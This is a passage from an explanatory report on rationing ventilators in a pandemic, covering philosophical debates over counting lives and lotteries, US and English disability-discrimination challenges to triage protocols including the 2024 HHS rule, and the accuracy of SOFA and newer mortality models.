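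Because each goal leaves something out, most ethicists combine several. Persad and colleagues combine five without assigning weights, and call the result a framework and "not an algorithm". *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to ranking the goals. It puts maximising benefits first and, as part of that goal, considers length of life only when patients have similar chances of survival. It also recommends that ventilators go first to front-line health workers.

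This advice does not settle whether Grace or Hugo should go first. If 60% and 55% count as similar chances, Hugo goes first because he is expected to live longer. Otherwise Grace goes first, as she also does if her job takes precedence over both considerations. In *Pandemic Justice*, Rhodes objects that the values behind these recommendations are inconsistent. That seems too strong, since values can conflict in a particular case without contradicting each other. But a computer cannot optimise for several values until someone decides how much of one to give up for another.

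### Taurek's case against counting lives

Every version of maximising benefits assumes that it is better to save more people. The American philosopher John Taurek denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his example, a supply of a drug can save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who each need a fifth. Taurek argued that nobody has a general duty to save the five, and that a rescuer should give everyone an equal chance.

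1. If David owned the drug, he could take it himself. The five have no right to it, and he does not wrong them by preferring his own life.
2. If David may prefer his own survival, then an outsider with no special obligation to either side may take David's point of view and give him the drug.
3. An outsider who may give David the drug has no duty to save the five. Their greater number therefore creates no such duty.
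4. Death is bad because of what the person who dies loses. Each of the six stands to lose one life, and nobody stands to lose five.
5. The five losses therefore don't add up to a loss that is worse for anyone than David's is for him, and Taurek saw no sense in calling an outcome worse if it is worse for nobody.
6. Since each person stands to lose the same thing, equal concern for all six calls for a coin toss, which gives everyone a 50% chance.

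In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), Derek Parfit attacked the second step. He argued that I may keep my own arm rather than lose it to save a stranger's life, but a bystander who can save either my arm or the stranger's life ought to save the life, so my permission to favour myself does not extend to other people. Parfit also argued that equal concern supports the opposite conclusion, because if each person counts for one, five people count for more than one person does.

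Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon answered without adding losses together. If a rescuer can save either of two people, their claims balance and a coin toss is fair. If a third person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, she can complain that her life made no difference to the decision. So the rescuer should save the two. Defenders of lotteries have a good response, which is to weight the odds. Giving the five a five-in-six chance and David a one-in-six chance lets every life make a difference and still leaves David some hope.

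Another reply is based on what people would choose before knowing their own position. If six people agree beforehand to save the larger group, and each is equally likely to end up as David, each has an 83% chance of living. A coin toss gives each of them a 50% chance. Taurek allowed that a public rescue service could follow such a policy if the people who jointly owned its equipment had reason to agree to it. Hospital ventilators are more like that equipment than like David's drug. But the agreement is only attractive to people who don't know which position they will be in. Someone with severe lung disease knows before any pandemic that a rule of saving the most lives will put her at a disadvantage, so the argument is weakest for the patients who would lose under that rule.

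The University of Pittsburgh defends saving more people by appealing to individuals' claims rather than to totals. It argues that each person has a claim on society to be protected from premature death, and that when society cannot meet every claim, it should meet as many as it can. This argument assumes that meeting more claims is better, which Taurek denied, but it shows that one need not be a utilitarian to think the number of people saved matters.

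Most ventilator decisions are between one patient and another, so Taurek's problem arises only over many decisions or when patients need a machine for different lengths of time. The algorithm in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* gives highest priority to patients with the best chance of surviving and the shortest need for treatment. A ventilator that would keep one patient alive for 20 days could instead treat two others for 10 days each, and giving it to those two means favoring the greater number.

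### Lotteries and first come, first served

One can reject Taurek's view and still want lotteries. A draw treats patients' claims as equal, is quick, needs little information, and is hard to corrupt. It also prevents a trivial difference from deciding who lives. For that reason, New York's rules use a draw within each colour, and Emanuel and colleagues prefer random selection to finer judgments about patients with similar prognoses. Persad and colleagues object that a lottery for everyone would ignore the difference between a patient who can gain 40 years and one who can gain four months.

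The number of lives lost by using a lottery depends on what would replace it. In the Rochester simulation, 36.3% of patients survived under a pure lottery, 37.6% under New York's rules and 39.2% under age bands. New York's rules did little better than the lottery because 86% of patients had SOFA scores of 7 or less, which put them in the same top priority class, where a lottery decided among them anyway. The case for a lottery is strong when scores separate patients this poorly, but it would be weaker if a score could accurately identify the patients who would die even with treatment.

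First come, first served also looks impartial. In *Ethical Guidelines for the Treatment of Patients*, DePergola (2020) defends it as a natural lottery in which people fall ill at random, doctors admit them as they fall ill, and nobody has to compare one person's worth with another's.

The critics reply that order of arrival is not random. People with money, information, transport and free time reach the front of a queue sooner, and Persad and colleagues point out that well-off transplant candidates have joined several waiting lists at once. Emanuel and colleagues add that a first-come, first-served rule would favour people who live near hospitals and penalise those who fell ill later because they had followed public health advice. They think the rule suits transplantable kidneys better, since patients who need a kidney can survive while they wait.

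These are good reasons not to choose first come, first served, but order of arrival still partly determines who gets a ventilator under a lottery. Patients arrive hour by hour, and a draw can include only those who are waiting when a ventilator becomes free. Someone who arrived a day earlier, when ventilators were still available, received one without entering a draw. Unless staff may reassign ventilators already in use, much of the allocation still depends on when patients arrive.

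### Taking a ventilator away

Suppose a patient has been on the last ventilator for five days and now has a 10% chance of surviving, while a newcomer who needs it has a 70% chance. If they had arrived together, a hospital trying to save the most lives would have chosen the newcomer. Defenders of withdrawal say that the first patient's arriving five days earlier should not change the decision, because neither patient owns the machine, both will die without it, and time of arrival has no moral weight. Doctors also accept in ordinary care that stopping a treatment is no worse than never starting it. On this view, if it would have been right to withhold the ventilator from the first patient, it is right to withdraw it now.

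Emanuel and colleagues agree with many guidelines that withdrawing a ventilator from one patient to save others is not killing and does not require that patient's consent. Forbidding withdrawal would also give doctors a reason to refuse a ventilator to a patient with doubtful prospects who might have done well if given a trial period.

The comparison with ordinary care is the weakest part of this argument. In ordinary care, doctors stop treatment because the patient refuses it or because it has stopped helping. In a shortage, they may stop treatment that the patient wants and that still offers some hope. The comparison fits a patient whom the ventilator can no longer save, where DePergola sees little ethical difficulty, but not a patient with a 40% chance of survival who loses the machine to someone with a 60% chance.

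Another objection is that patients who are given a ventilator rely on keeping it. In *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*, Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues (2020) report that some Central Texas residents thought it unfair to take a ventilator from a person who had already met the criteria for getting one. *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds* tries to prevent this expectation by having doctors present ventilation from the start as a trial of limited length. This is honest and removes the charge of a broken promise, but a patient who cannot breathe can hardly negotiate the terms.

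Withdrawal is also hard to reconcile with a doctor's duty to the current patient. Protocols therefore give the decision to a triage officer, but somebody at the bedside must still remove the tube and care for the person who dies. Emanuel and colleagues concede that this would be extremely traumatic and that some clinicians might refuse. That distress is a reason against withdrawal, and the rule cannot save lives if staff refuse to carry it out. But distress does not prove that withdrawal is wrong, since clinicians also suffer when they turn away a patient they could have saved. White and Lo's proposals include expert palliative care, protective equipment so that relatives can be present, video calls when they cannot, and emotional support for staff.

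Frequent withdrawal can defeat its own purpose. If patients need 12 days on a ventilator to recover, and staff replace each one after 4 days with a new patient whose prognosis looks slightly better, the ventilator is always in use but nobody recovers. White and Lo warn of this "rapid cycling" and support withdrawal only after a trial of adequate length and only for a large difference in prognosis. Minnesota similarly bans removing a ventilator by random draw, and Germany went much further in 2022 by outlawing withdrawal for reallocation.

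The claim that withdrawing and withholding treatment are morally equal is hardest to defend for people who live with their own ventilators. A man with a spinal injury may have used the same machine at home for ten years. If only the outcome mattered, a hospital could take it from him for a patient with a better prognosis. The Minnesota Department of Health does not allow this. People who depend on a ventilator outside critical care keep it, and the ordinary allocation criteria apply to them only if they fall ill and need a different ventilator in a critical care unit.

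One defence of this rule is that the man's ventilator was never part of the hospital's supply. This resembles Taurek's first premise, that David may use a drug he owns. Yet ownership is probably not the whole reason, since few people would approve of taking the machine if an insurer owned it. The man has also built his life around the ventilator, and it is almost part of his body. If ten years of reliance give him such a strong claim to keep it, it is difficult to insist that five days of reliance give a patient no claim at all.

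### Who may choose the goal

Experts have an obvious claim to estimate survival and point out contradictions in a policy, but a weaker claim to choose its goal, because they disagree about the goal themselves and other people will bear the consequences. Elected officials can be voted out, and only they can bind every hospital and protect doctors from lawsuits. Some opponents of public consultation add that elected representatives already speak for the public and that open debate about rationing would spread emotion and confusion.

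Organisers hold deliberative forums to find out what people think once they know the facts. The largest set of forums on ventilators took place in Maryland between 2012 and 2014. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Daugherty Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) reports on 15 half-day forums with 324 people, eight for the general public and seven for health and disaster workers. Participants read about an influenza pandemic, discussed six principles in small groups and questioned a panel of experts, whom the organisers had told to give facts but not opinions. Schoch-Spana and colleagues repeated the exercise with 30 people in Texas in 2018. Afterwards, participants in both states said how often officials should use each principle.

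| Principle | Maryland: often or always | Maryland: never or rarely | Texas: often or always | Texas: never or rarely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to survive the illness | 71% | 8% | 87% | 7% |
| Likely to live longest afterwards | 56% | 16% | 50% | 27% |
| Value to others in the pandemic | 48% | 21% | 40% | 20% |
| Fewest life stages lived | 30% | 28% | 33% | 30% |
| First come, first served | 21% | 48% | 27% | 40% |
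| Lottery | 4% | 82% | 10% | 80% |

The participants cared most about survival, and they disliked the lottery far more than most ethicists do. One Texan asked, "Are we going to play bingo with my life?" Opinion was almost evenly split on the principle of favouring people who have lived through fewer of life's stages, although White and Lo cited the Maryland forums as public support for it.

The wording of a question also affects which goal ranks first, so a planner could honestly report either saving the most life-years or survival of the current illness as the public's favourite. In *Getting Real* (Elson, Gwon and colleagues, 2021), 37.6% of Marylanders chose the most life-years when asked which principle to use first, and 31.2% chose survival of the current illness.

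About 62% of respondents in each state accepted that staff should sometimes move a ventilator from one patient who needs it to another. In Maryland, 22% rejected this and 15% were unsure. Elson and colleagues report that about half of the Maryland respondents changed their minds on the issue during the day, after recognising that reallocation would probably save more lives. This could mean that discussion improves judgment, or that views on the subject are easily changed.

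Londoners reached different conclusions in the summer of 2020, when Kuylen and colleagues held four two-hour online workshops with 22 people. The participants firmly rejected priority for the young and preferred saving lives to saving life-years. Some said that retirement is when people finally start their own projects. They also disliked lotteries but could tolerate first come, first served. They did not settle on a single principle, but ended with a concern for equality, efficiency and the protection of vulnerable people. The organisers had made a point of recruiting people over 60, and COVID-19 had just killed many older people in care homes, which may partly explain the contrast with Maryland.

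None of these groups was representative. In Texas, 70% of participants had a college degree, and all the exercises relied on volunteers. A larger and more balanced sample would correct that, but a majority can still want something unjust. Some lay participants in Maryland thought that prisoners and undocumented immigrants should come after "more deserving" people. White and Lo rule out race, sex, religion, wealth, intellectual disability, citizenship and social status as criteria, whatever the public prefers. Persad and colleagues likewise hold that a legitimate system needs a fair procedure, but that a fair procedure cannot by itself make the result just. If they are right, the public can use deliberation only to choose among goals that are already morally defensible.

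Maryland shows how difficult it is to put this into practice. The team that wrote the state's framework in 2017 kept survival as the main criterion. They replaced life-years with a penalty only for patients likely to die within a year, because forum participants had worried about people whose lives are shorter as a result of racism and poor care. They dropped value to others, though it had ranked third, but gave extra priority to pregnant women. Elson and colleagues defend dropping value to others by citing bioethicists who oppose priority scores for front-line workers. But bioethicists were divided, and Emanuel and colleagues had recommended giving those workers priority. The drafters were choosing between values when they dropped this criterion, and they overruled the public.

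The state never adopted a plan. When COVID-19 arrived, five private hospital systems turned the 2017 framework into a working protocol and sent drafts to the governor. An executive order could have applied the protocol to every hospital and given doctors legal immunity, but the governor decided not to issue one unless the situation required it. The five systems asked others not to circulate their draft, to avoid competing versions. At a small hospital on Maryland's Eastern Shore, the director of chaplaincy had to search for guidance on what to do if ventilators ran out.

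## Disability and age discrimination challenges to ventilator protocols

Discrimination law in the United States already ruled out some of the goals that Maryland's drafters treated as available. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, which includes almost every hospital. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 covers state governments and private businesses. *Disability Discrimination Law Applies to Medical Rationing Decisions* (2022) explains that together the two laws apply to both public and private hospitals. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 protects against age discrimination in federally funded programmes. All three laws continue to apply in an emergency.

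The Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces these laws in health care. From March 2020, disability groups filed complaints with the office about several states' triage plans, without waiting for a patient to lose a ventilator.

### The complaints against state plans

Two advocacy groups filed a complaint on 24 March 2020 about a 2010 document attached to Alabama's emergency plan, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*. The document allegedly let hospitals deny ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia". It also seemed to treat age as a ground for exclusion. The Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School notes that no survival data supported Alabama's exclusions.

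Alabama had released new guidelines in February 2020, but the old criteria were still on state websites and it was unclear whether they applied. According to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), the state agreed on 8 April, 15 days after the complaint, to take down the old criteria, announce that they were not in effect, and keep similar provisions and age cutoffs out of future guidelines.

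Washington State also faced a complaint in March, over guidance that told triage teams to consider a patient's loss of energy, physical ability and cognition. A complaint against Pennsylvania followed on 3 April. The state's plan listed impairments that worsened a patient's priority score, and the complainants objected that it did not require anyone to examine how an impairment affected the individual. White and Lo had defended low priority as fairer than exclusion. HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020) treated automatic low priority for particular disabilities as a problem too, and the state removed it.

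Tennessee's plan allegedly disqualified people with advanced neuromuscular disease, metastatic cancer, traumatic brain injury or dementia. Arkansas Online's *Tennessee reaches medical care pact* reported that Governor Bill Lee's administration had inherited the plan and did not intend to use it. The June 2020 revision nevertheless did much more than delete the list. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (2020), one of the groups that welcomed the revision, noted that the federal Office for Civil Rights had never before addressed how much treatment a patient would need. Utah made similar changes in August, after a complaint that its plan disqualified people with cystic fibrosis, among others. Roger Severino, the office's director at the time, called Utah's plan "the best yet".

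The table compares the changes HHS announced in its Alabama and Pennsylvania releases, in *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) and in *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020). A dash means the announcement lists no such change.

| Change | Alabama | Pennsylvania | Tennessee | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion or automatic low priority for listed disabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
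| Individual assessment using medical evidence | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No age cutoffs | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| No judgments about quality of life | – | Yes | – | – |
| No use of long-term life expectancy | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| No penalty for needing more treatment or longer treatment | – | – | If the need is due to age or disability | Yes |
| Adjustment of the survival score for disabilities | – | – | Yes | Yes |
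| Patients keep ventilators they bring to hospital | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| No pressure on patients to refuse treatment | – | – | – | Yes |

The states negotiated these changes. HHS closed all four cases without a finding of liability and described the Utah process as voluntary mediation, but it kept the right to act against any Pennsylvania hospital that applied the revised plan in a discriminatory way. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network called Tennessee's changes "precedent-setting", although the agreement does not bind hospitals in other states. Those hospitals are still subject to the statutes, and their lawyers could see from the agreements how HHS was likely to interpret those laws.

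By that summer, the agreements barred Tennessee and Utah from using the points that Pittsburgh's first policy, the most widely copied protocol, added for chronic illness. Pittsburgh dropped those points months later.

Age has weaker protection than disability. The Network for Public Health Law's *CSC Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021) describes federal guidance that puts individual assessment first but allows age as one clinical factor in it. Age limits like those in northern Italy would have broken Alabama's promise. The age bands in the Rochester simulation would probably break it too, since they rank people by age alone. Yet a survival model that uses age as one input among many looks like clinical evidence, even when it puts patients in nearly the same order as ranking by age would. Pittsburgh's tie-breaker is harder to fit into the guidance because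 it favours the younger patient for fairness, not because of any prediction.

### Home ventilators in New York and frailty scores in England

Tennessee and Utah promised people who live on ventilators that they could keep their own machines when they went to hospital. New York's 2015 guidelines protected long-term users only outside acute care hospitals. For example, a woman with muscular dystrophy who came in with pneumonia would enter triage with everyone else, and she could lose the ventilator she had brought if her SOFA score was high.

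In October 2020, Disability Rights New York sued Governor Andrew Cuomo in federal court on behalf of ventilator users and groups including Not Dead Yet. The suit ended without a ruling on whether New York's ventilator guidelines discriminated. The state had never activated them, so no plaintiff had lost a ventilator under them. This weakened the plaintiffs' position, because federal courts normally require an actual or imminent injury. But a rule can do harm before anyone activates it if ventilator users with breathing trouble stay home for fear of losing their machines.

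The English dispute moved faster. In March 2020 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service, told hospitals to assess every adult with the Clinical Frailty Scale on admission. The scale runs from 1 for very fit people to 9 for the terminally ill, and the score rises as a person needs more help with daily life. Doctors were to consider whether intensive care was appropriate for patients who scored 5 or higher.

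Researchers had developed the scale for older people, in whom growing dependence often signals declining health. A 30-year-old with cerebral palsy who has needed help with washing and dressing since childhood would score 6 or 7, even if her lungs were healthy. Lawyers for disabled people threatened to take NICE to court, and within days it amended the guideline. Doctors were now to assess younger adults and people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism individually, without using the scale.

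The English change was also a concession, since no judge ruled on the guideline. Tennessee and Utah kept their survival score and adjusted it for a disability, whereas NICE stopped applying its scale to whole groups. This removes the error but leaves doctors without a common measure for those patients, and their unstructured judgments can contain the same assumptions about dependence that made the score misleading.

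### The 2024 rule and its status in late 2026

Four years later HHS put much of what it had negotiated into a regulation, which took effect on 8 July 2024. Under the text of HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), a hospital that receives the department's money may not deny or limit treatment for any of these reasons:

- bias or stereotypes about a disability
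- a judgment that the patient will be a burden on others
- a belief that a disabled person's life has less value or is not worth living

The text also covers disabled patients who need treatment for a separate condition, such as a man with Down syndrome who has pneumonia. The hospital must offer him any clinically appropriate treatment that it would offer a similar patient without the disability.

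In one of the department's examples, a man with Alzheimer's disease needs a ventilator for pneumonia, and his doctor unlawfully refuses because he thinks that life with Alzheimer's is of no benefit to the patient. The refusal would be lawful if the doctor had reasonably concluded from medical evidence that the man's Alzheimer's made ventilation clinically inappropriate for him. Because the patient is denied a ventilator in both cases, enforcement depends on the reasons the doctor gives and the evidence behind them.

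The Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) prohibits hospitals from giving disabled people unequal access to treatment by using any tool that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. The British scale applies such a discount by counting years with impaired mobility for less.

HHS dealt with crisis standards of care mostly in the preamble, the long explanation that it published with the regulation:

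- **Exclusions.** A hospital may exclude everyone with a given disability only if the treatment has no chance of achieving its physical purpose in any of them. Ventilation works for many people with Down syndrome, so a hospital cannot exclude them as a group.
- **Long-term survival.** Hospitals may not give disabled patients lower priority because they are likely to die sooner after treatment. HHS reasoned that crisis standards deal with a temporary shortage, and that survival years later is hard to predict and has little to do with whether the treatment works.
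- **Use of resources.** Giving a disabled patient lower priority because she may need more of a scarce treatment "can" break the law. HHS left open when it does.
- **Scores.** Staff may have to adjust the SOFA score of someone who has never been able to speak, because the points that the Glasgow Coma Scale adds for this do not reflect a higher risk of death.
- **Trial periods.** Some disabilities slow a patient's response to ventilation. A hospital that reviews patients after a fixed time may have to give them longer.

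The last point bears on New York's rules, under which a patient who has not improved by the fifth day can lose the ventilator. But giving a slow responder more time keeps the ventilator from the next patient, and HHS made an exception for changes that would fundamentally alter the trial.

Seventeen states sued over the regulation in September 2024. News From The States' *After states sue, Trump administration walks away from disability rights enforcement* (2026) reports that the case began as an attack on protections for transgender people and ended in a rollback of protections for disabled people generally. In January 2026, nine of the states asked the court to block all of the updated regulations. In June, the Justice Department concluded that federal law does not require states to serve disabled people in the community when they could be in institutions. HHS then changed sides and joined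 the remaining states in asking the court to rule against its own provisions on community services.

The judge granted the request on 23 September 2026. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF) explains that the order struck down the community-integration provisions nationwide and left the rest of the 2024 rule in place. The National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice’s Proposed Resolution* (2026) had described the proposed settlement the same way. The court dismissed the states' other claims without prejudice, so the states can refile them. A separate HHS rule that autumn, which DREDF (2026) condemned, removed Section 504 protection for people with gender dysphoria.

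The provisions on medical treatment therefore remain in force in late 2026, and HHS still uses them. In August it wrote to hospitals in Dallas about a newborn with a serious congenital condition. It restated the ban on treating a disabled person's life as less valuable and added that the law leaves reasonable medical judgment to clinicians.

The preamble's passages on crisis standards carry less legal weight than the regulation itself. In April 2025, HHS announced that the preamble's comments on gender dysphoria had no legal force. The same reasoning would apply to its comments on life expectancy and use of resources. A hospital that ignored those comments would still have to defend itself under the regulation's binding text, but it could argue that the department had read too much into that text.

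### Can a hospital rank patients by chance of survival?

Both sides in the legal debate accept that a hospital should correct a score that overstates a disabled patient's risk. They disagree about patients whose disability does lower their chance of survival.

Samuel Bagenstos, a University of Michigan law professor who later became HHS's chief lawyer, argued against rationing by disability in two papers. In *Who Gets the Ventilator?* (2020), he argued that a protocol that names a disability and lowers priority for it discriminates openly, so nobody needs to prove a hidden motive. He also argued that a disability cannot disqualify a patient if it does not stop the treatment from working. This answers a defense hospitals might raise, that the law protects only "qualified" people and a patient with a poor outlook is not qualified for a scarce ventilator. Bagenstos accepted that imminent death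 might be relevant, but only with assurances about how doctors predict it.

In *May Hospitals Withhold Ventilators from COVID-19 Patients with Pre-Existing Disabilities?*, Bagenstos (2020) proposed that hospitals instead use factors unrelated to disability, and a lottery where those factors do not settle who gets a ventilator. He thought this more democratic, because disabled people have little access to the political processes that produce rationing policies. Lotteries were unpopular in the Maryland and Texas forums, but that does not refute him, because he objects to majorities making rules whose burdens fall on a minority.

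Govind Persad, the bioethicist and lawyer behind the "complete lives system", replied a month later in *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic* (2020). He reads the law as letting hospitals consider a patient's chance of survival, likely use of scarce treatment and even life expectancy afterwards, if they rely on medical evidence rather than stereotypes. He identified two alternatives among the critics' proposals. One is to select patients at random, and the other is to consider only whether a patient can benefit, not how likely or large the benefit is.

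A hypothetical case shows what each side would give up. Iris has muscular dystrophy, which has weakened her breathing muscles, and her chance of surviving with a ventilator is 45%. Jack has no disability, and his chance is 60%. Both will die without one. If a hundred such pairs arrive and each pair has one ventilator, giving it to the patient more likely to survive would save 60 people on average, seven or eight more than a coin toss would. But none of the hundred patients in Iris's position would get a ventilator, although about 45 of them would have survived with one.

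Persad accused the critics of treating disabled people as a single group. A wheelchair user with healthy lungs and a 70% chance of survival would rank above Jack but would have only an even chance in a lottery. Persad also pointed to less visible victims, who would include the seven or eight people who die because of the lottery, since nobody can name them. These are good arguments against the claim that lotteries protect disabled people in general, but Iris still loses every time when patients are ranked.

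His comparison with other pandemic measures is less persuasive. Physical distancing and postponed operations also burdened some disabled people, and governments justified them by the lives they saved. But distancing rules applied to everybody, while clinicians use a triage score to move an individual patient to the back of the queue, which is much closer to what discrimination law is meant to prevent.

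The 2024 preamble does not settle whether ranking Iris second is lawful. In one sentence, HHS objected to lower priority for a disability that "does not impact short-term mortality". Iris's disability does affect it, so the ranking seems lawful. The next sentence allows a disability to count only if it is severe enough to prevent treatment from working or the patient from surviving until about hospital discharge. With a 45% chance, Iris does not meet that description, so by this test the ranking seems unlawful.

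HHS also wrote that estimates of mortality should relate to the illness that brought the patient in, not to an earlier disability. The two are hard to separate for Iris, whose weak muscles make the infection more dangerous to her than to Jack. The department considered that anyone ill enough to need a ventilator and tube feeding would almost certainly count as disabled. If so, every ranking of these patients by severity favours some disabled people over others, and the law can hardly forbid all such rankings.

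Under Section 504 regulations, a hospital may use a criterion that tends to screen out disabled people if the criterion is necessary for the programme it offers. Ranking patients by survival is necessary if the programme's purpose is to save as many lives as possible in a shortage, but not if its purpose is to treat people who can benefit, since a lottery among them would also achieve that. The legal answer therefore depends on which purpose is chosen, and none of the American complaints produced a court ruling that chooses one.

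Persad is probably right that current law permits ranking by the chance of leaving hospital alive, if only because HHS negotiated plans in Tennessee and Utah that do this. The same agreements contradict his view on life expectancy. In *Rationing and Disability*, Hellman and Nicholson (2021) proposed a compromise that reserves some resources for efficiency and some for equity. With ten ventilators, for instance, a hospital could give seven to the patients most likely to survive and draw lots for the other three among everyone who could benefit. Iris would then have some chance of getting one. No statute sets the split, so planners would have to decide how many more expected deaths to accept to give her that chance.

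### What an optimizer may still use

A hospital that receives federal money cannot use a computer to find the allocation rule that maximises years of life adjusted for disability, because the binding text of the 2024 regulation prohibits that discount. It also may not penalise a disability for burdening others or for making a life less valuable. Maximising unadjusted life-years is legally risky in a crisis, because patients whose disabilities shorten their lives would rank lower.

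If staff rank the four patients from the comparison of protocols only by their chance of leaving hospital alive, Ann, who has terminal cancer, comes first, Ben and Carol tie, and Dan is last. Two ventilators then save an average of 1.5 patients, compared with 1.4 under Pittsburgh's revised policy, but the expected gain in life-years falls from 35 to about 18. HHS allowed hospitals to consider death "shortly" after discharge but didn't define the word, so it remains uncertain whether one-year and six-month tests, such as the one that puts Ann last in Pittsburgh, are legal.

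Predicted length of treatment is also a questionable input. When patients are equally likely to survive, a computer that maximises lives saved will pass over a patient whose disability slows her recovery, because she will need the ventilator for longer. Utah told its hospitals not to consider how long a patient will need a ventilator. Minnesota prefers patients who will need one for a much shorter time, which the 2024 preamble makes harder to defend when a disability explains the difference.

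Limits on which ventilators can be allocated are simpler to program. A hospital that follows the Tennessee and Utah agreements excludes ventilators that patients brought with them, and the computer allocates the rest.

Diagnoses are the hardest input to handle. Deleting every disability from the data to comply with a ban on ranking by disability would lead the system to treat a low coma score in a man who has never spoken as a sign of new brain damage. To adjust his score, as the law may require, the system needs data on his disability and his score before he fell ill.

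## Predicting who will survive

The SOFA score is also inaccurate for many patients who have no disability. Since 2020, researchers have measured these errors by comparing scores with patients' outcomes in more than 100,000 hospital stays.

### How a mortality model is built

Whoever builds a mortality model has to choose whose records to use, which facts about those patients to include, which outcome to predict and over what period. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, built a simple model for a pandemic surge and chose as follows:

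- Population: 7,660 adults who needed life support at 22 hospitals around Chicago and St Louis between March 2020 and March 2022. Life support meant a ventilator, drugs to raise blood pressure, or oxygen for badly failing lungs. The team sampled the records so that 90% of admissions were COVID-19 cases.
- Inputs: age, and the worst value of each SOFA component in the previous 48 hours. A component that nobody had measured counted as normal.
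- Outcome: death in intensive care or transfer to a hospice.
- Time horizon: until the patient had been off life support for more than eight hours.

A computer then used logistic regression, one of the simplest forms of machine learning, to find the weights for age and SOFA that best fitted the outcomes at 12 of the hospitals. In the new score, each year of age above 18 adds 0.26 points to the SOFA total. A 68-year-old with a SOFA score of 5 gets 18 points, and a 38-year-old with a SOFA score of 10 gets about 15. The younger patient therefore has the lower predicted risk, whereas on SOFA alone the older patient would. The team tested the new score on records from the other ten hospitals, because a model usually fits the records it came from better than new ones.

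### Calibration and AUC in small numbers

Suppose a model gives five patients these risks of death.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Died |
| B | 40% | Survived |
| C | 30% | Died |
| D | 20% | Survived |
| E | 10% | Survived |

AUC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor makes six pairs. The model gave A a higher risk than all three survivors, and gave C a higher risk than D and E but not B. It ranked five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.83.

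Calibration measures whether the predicted risks are the right size. These five risks add up to 1.6 expected deaths, and two patients died, which is close for so few patients. Halving every risk would lower the expected deaths to 0.8 without changing the order or the AUC. Giving all five patients a risk of 40% would match the two deaths exactly, but the AUC would be only 0.5.

To choose between two patients, a hospital needs only the right order. If it refuses everyone above a fixed risk, it needs calibration too.

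A model can save fewer lives than its AUC suggests. Suppose 100 pairs of patients compete for 100 ventilators, one for each pair. Everyone without a ventilator dies, and so do three quarters of those who get one. Choosing by coin toss saves 25 people. The choice affects the number of survivors only in the 37 or 38 pairs in which exactly one patient would survive with the ventilator. Choosing the patient ranked higher by a model with an AUC of 0.59 saves about 28 people. An AUC of 0.75 raises that to about 34, and perfect prediction to about 44.

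### How well SOFA and newer models predicted COVID-19 deaths

The death rate and the AUC of 0.59 in that example come from real patients. NEJM Journal Watch describes a study of 675 people with COVID-19 who needed ventilators in 18 US intensive care units between March and August 2020. Nearly three quarters died or went to a hospice. *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)* reports an AUC of 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.63) for SOFA scores from the 48 hours before intubation. Other results vary widely, mainly because researchers tested different patients at different moments.

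| Score | Patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA before intubation | 675 ventilated COVID-19 patients | 0.59 |
| First SOFA in intensive care | COVID-19 patients who needed ventilation | 0.57 |
| Average SOFA over the stay | Same patients | 0.77 |
| SOFA in severe respiratory distress | 320 COVID-19 patients in Detroit | 0.88 |
| SOFA before life support | 4,026 patients near St Louis | 0.54 |
| New York's three SOFA bands | Same patients | 0.51 |
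| SOFA plus age | Same patients | 0.62 |
| APACHE IVa | 1,179 ventilated COVID-19 patients | 0.67 |
| C-TIME | Same patients | 0.75 |
| SOFA-2 | General intensive care patients | 0.77 |

The Detroit result comes from *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction*. Only 111 of its 320 patients went on ventilators, so the sample included many people whose recovery was easy to predict. SOFA scores vary less among patients who all need a ventilator. Most of these patients die of lung failure, as ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation* points out, but lung function accounts for only 4 of SOFA's 24 points.

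The timing of the measurement also matters. *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality* found an AUC of 0.57 for the first score and 0.77 for the average over the stay. A triage officer cannot use that average, because most of the scores in it are recorded on days after the decision. The finding gives some support to reassessing patients already on a ventilator.

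The result most damaging to the protocols themselves comes from Hermsen and colleagues, who sorted the St Louis patients into New York's three SOFA bands. The bands had an AUC of 0.51, hardly better than a coin toss at separating those who died from those who survived. Adding age to the full score raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.62. The paper's abstract gives 0.66 for the score with age, but the detailed results give that figure for the hospitals that supplied the weights.

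C-TIME, the most accurate of the COVID-19 models in the table, was fitted to data from ventilated COVID-19 patients. Its inputs include age, chronic lung disease, blood pressure and oxygen levels. In the same patients it did better than APACHE IVa, a general intensive care model with 145 variables. But C-TIME also uses the number of days a patient spent on steroids and on noninvasive breathing support before intubation. Both numbers depend partly on when doctors chose to intubate, so two equally ill patients could get different priority because one hospital waited longer.

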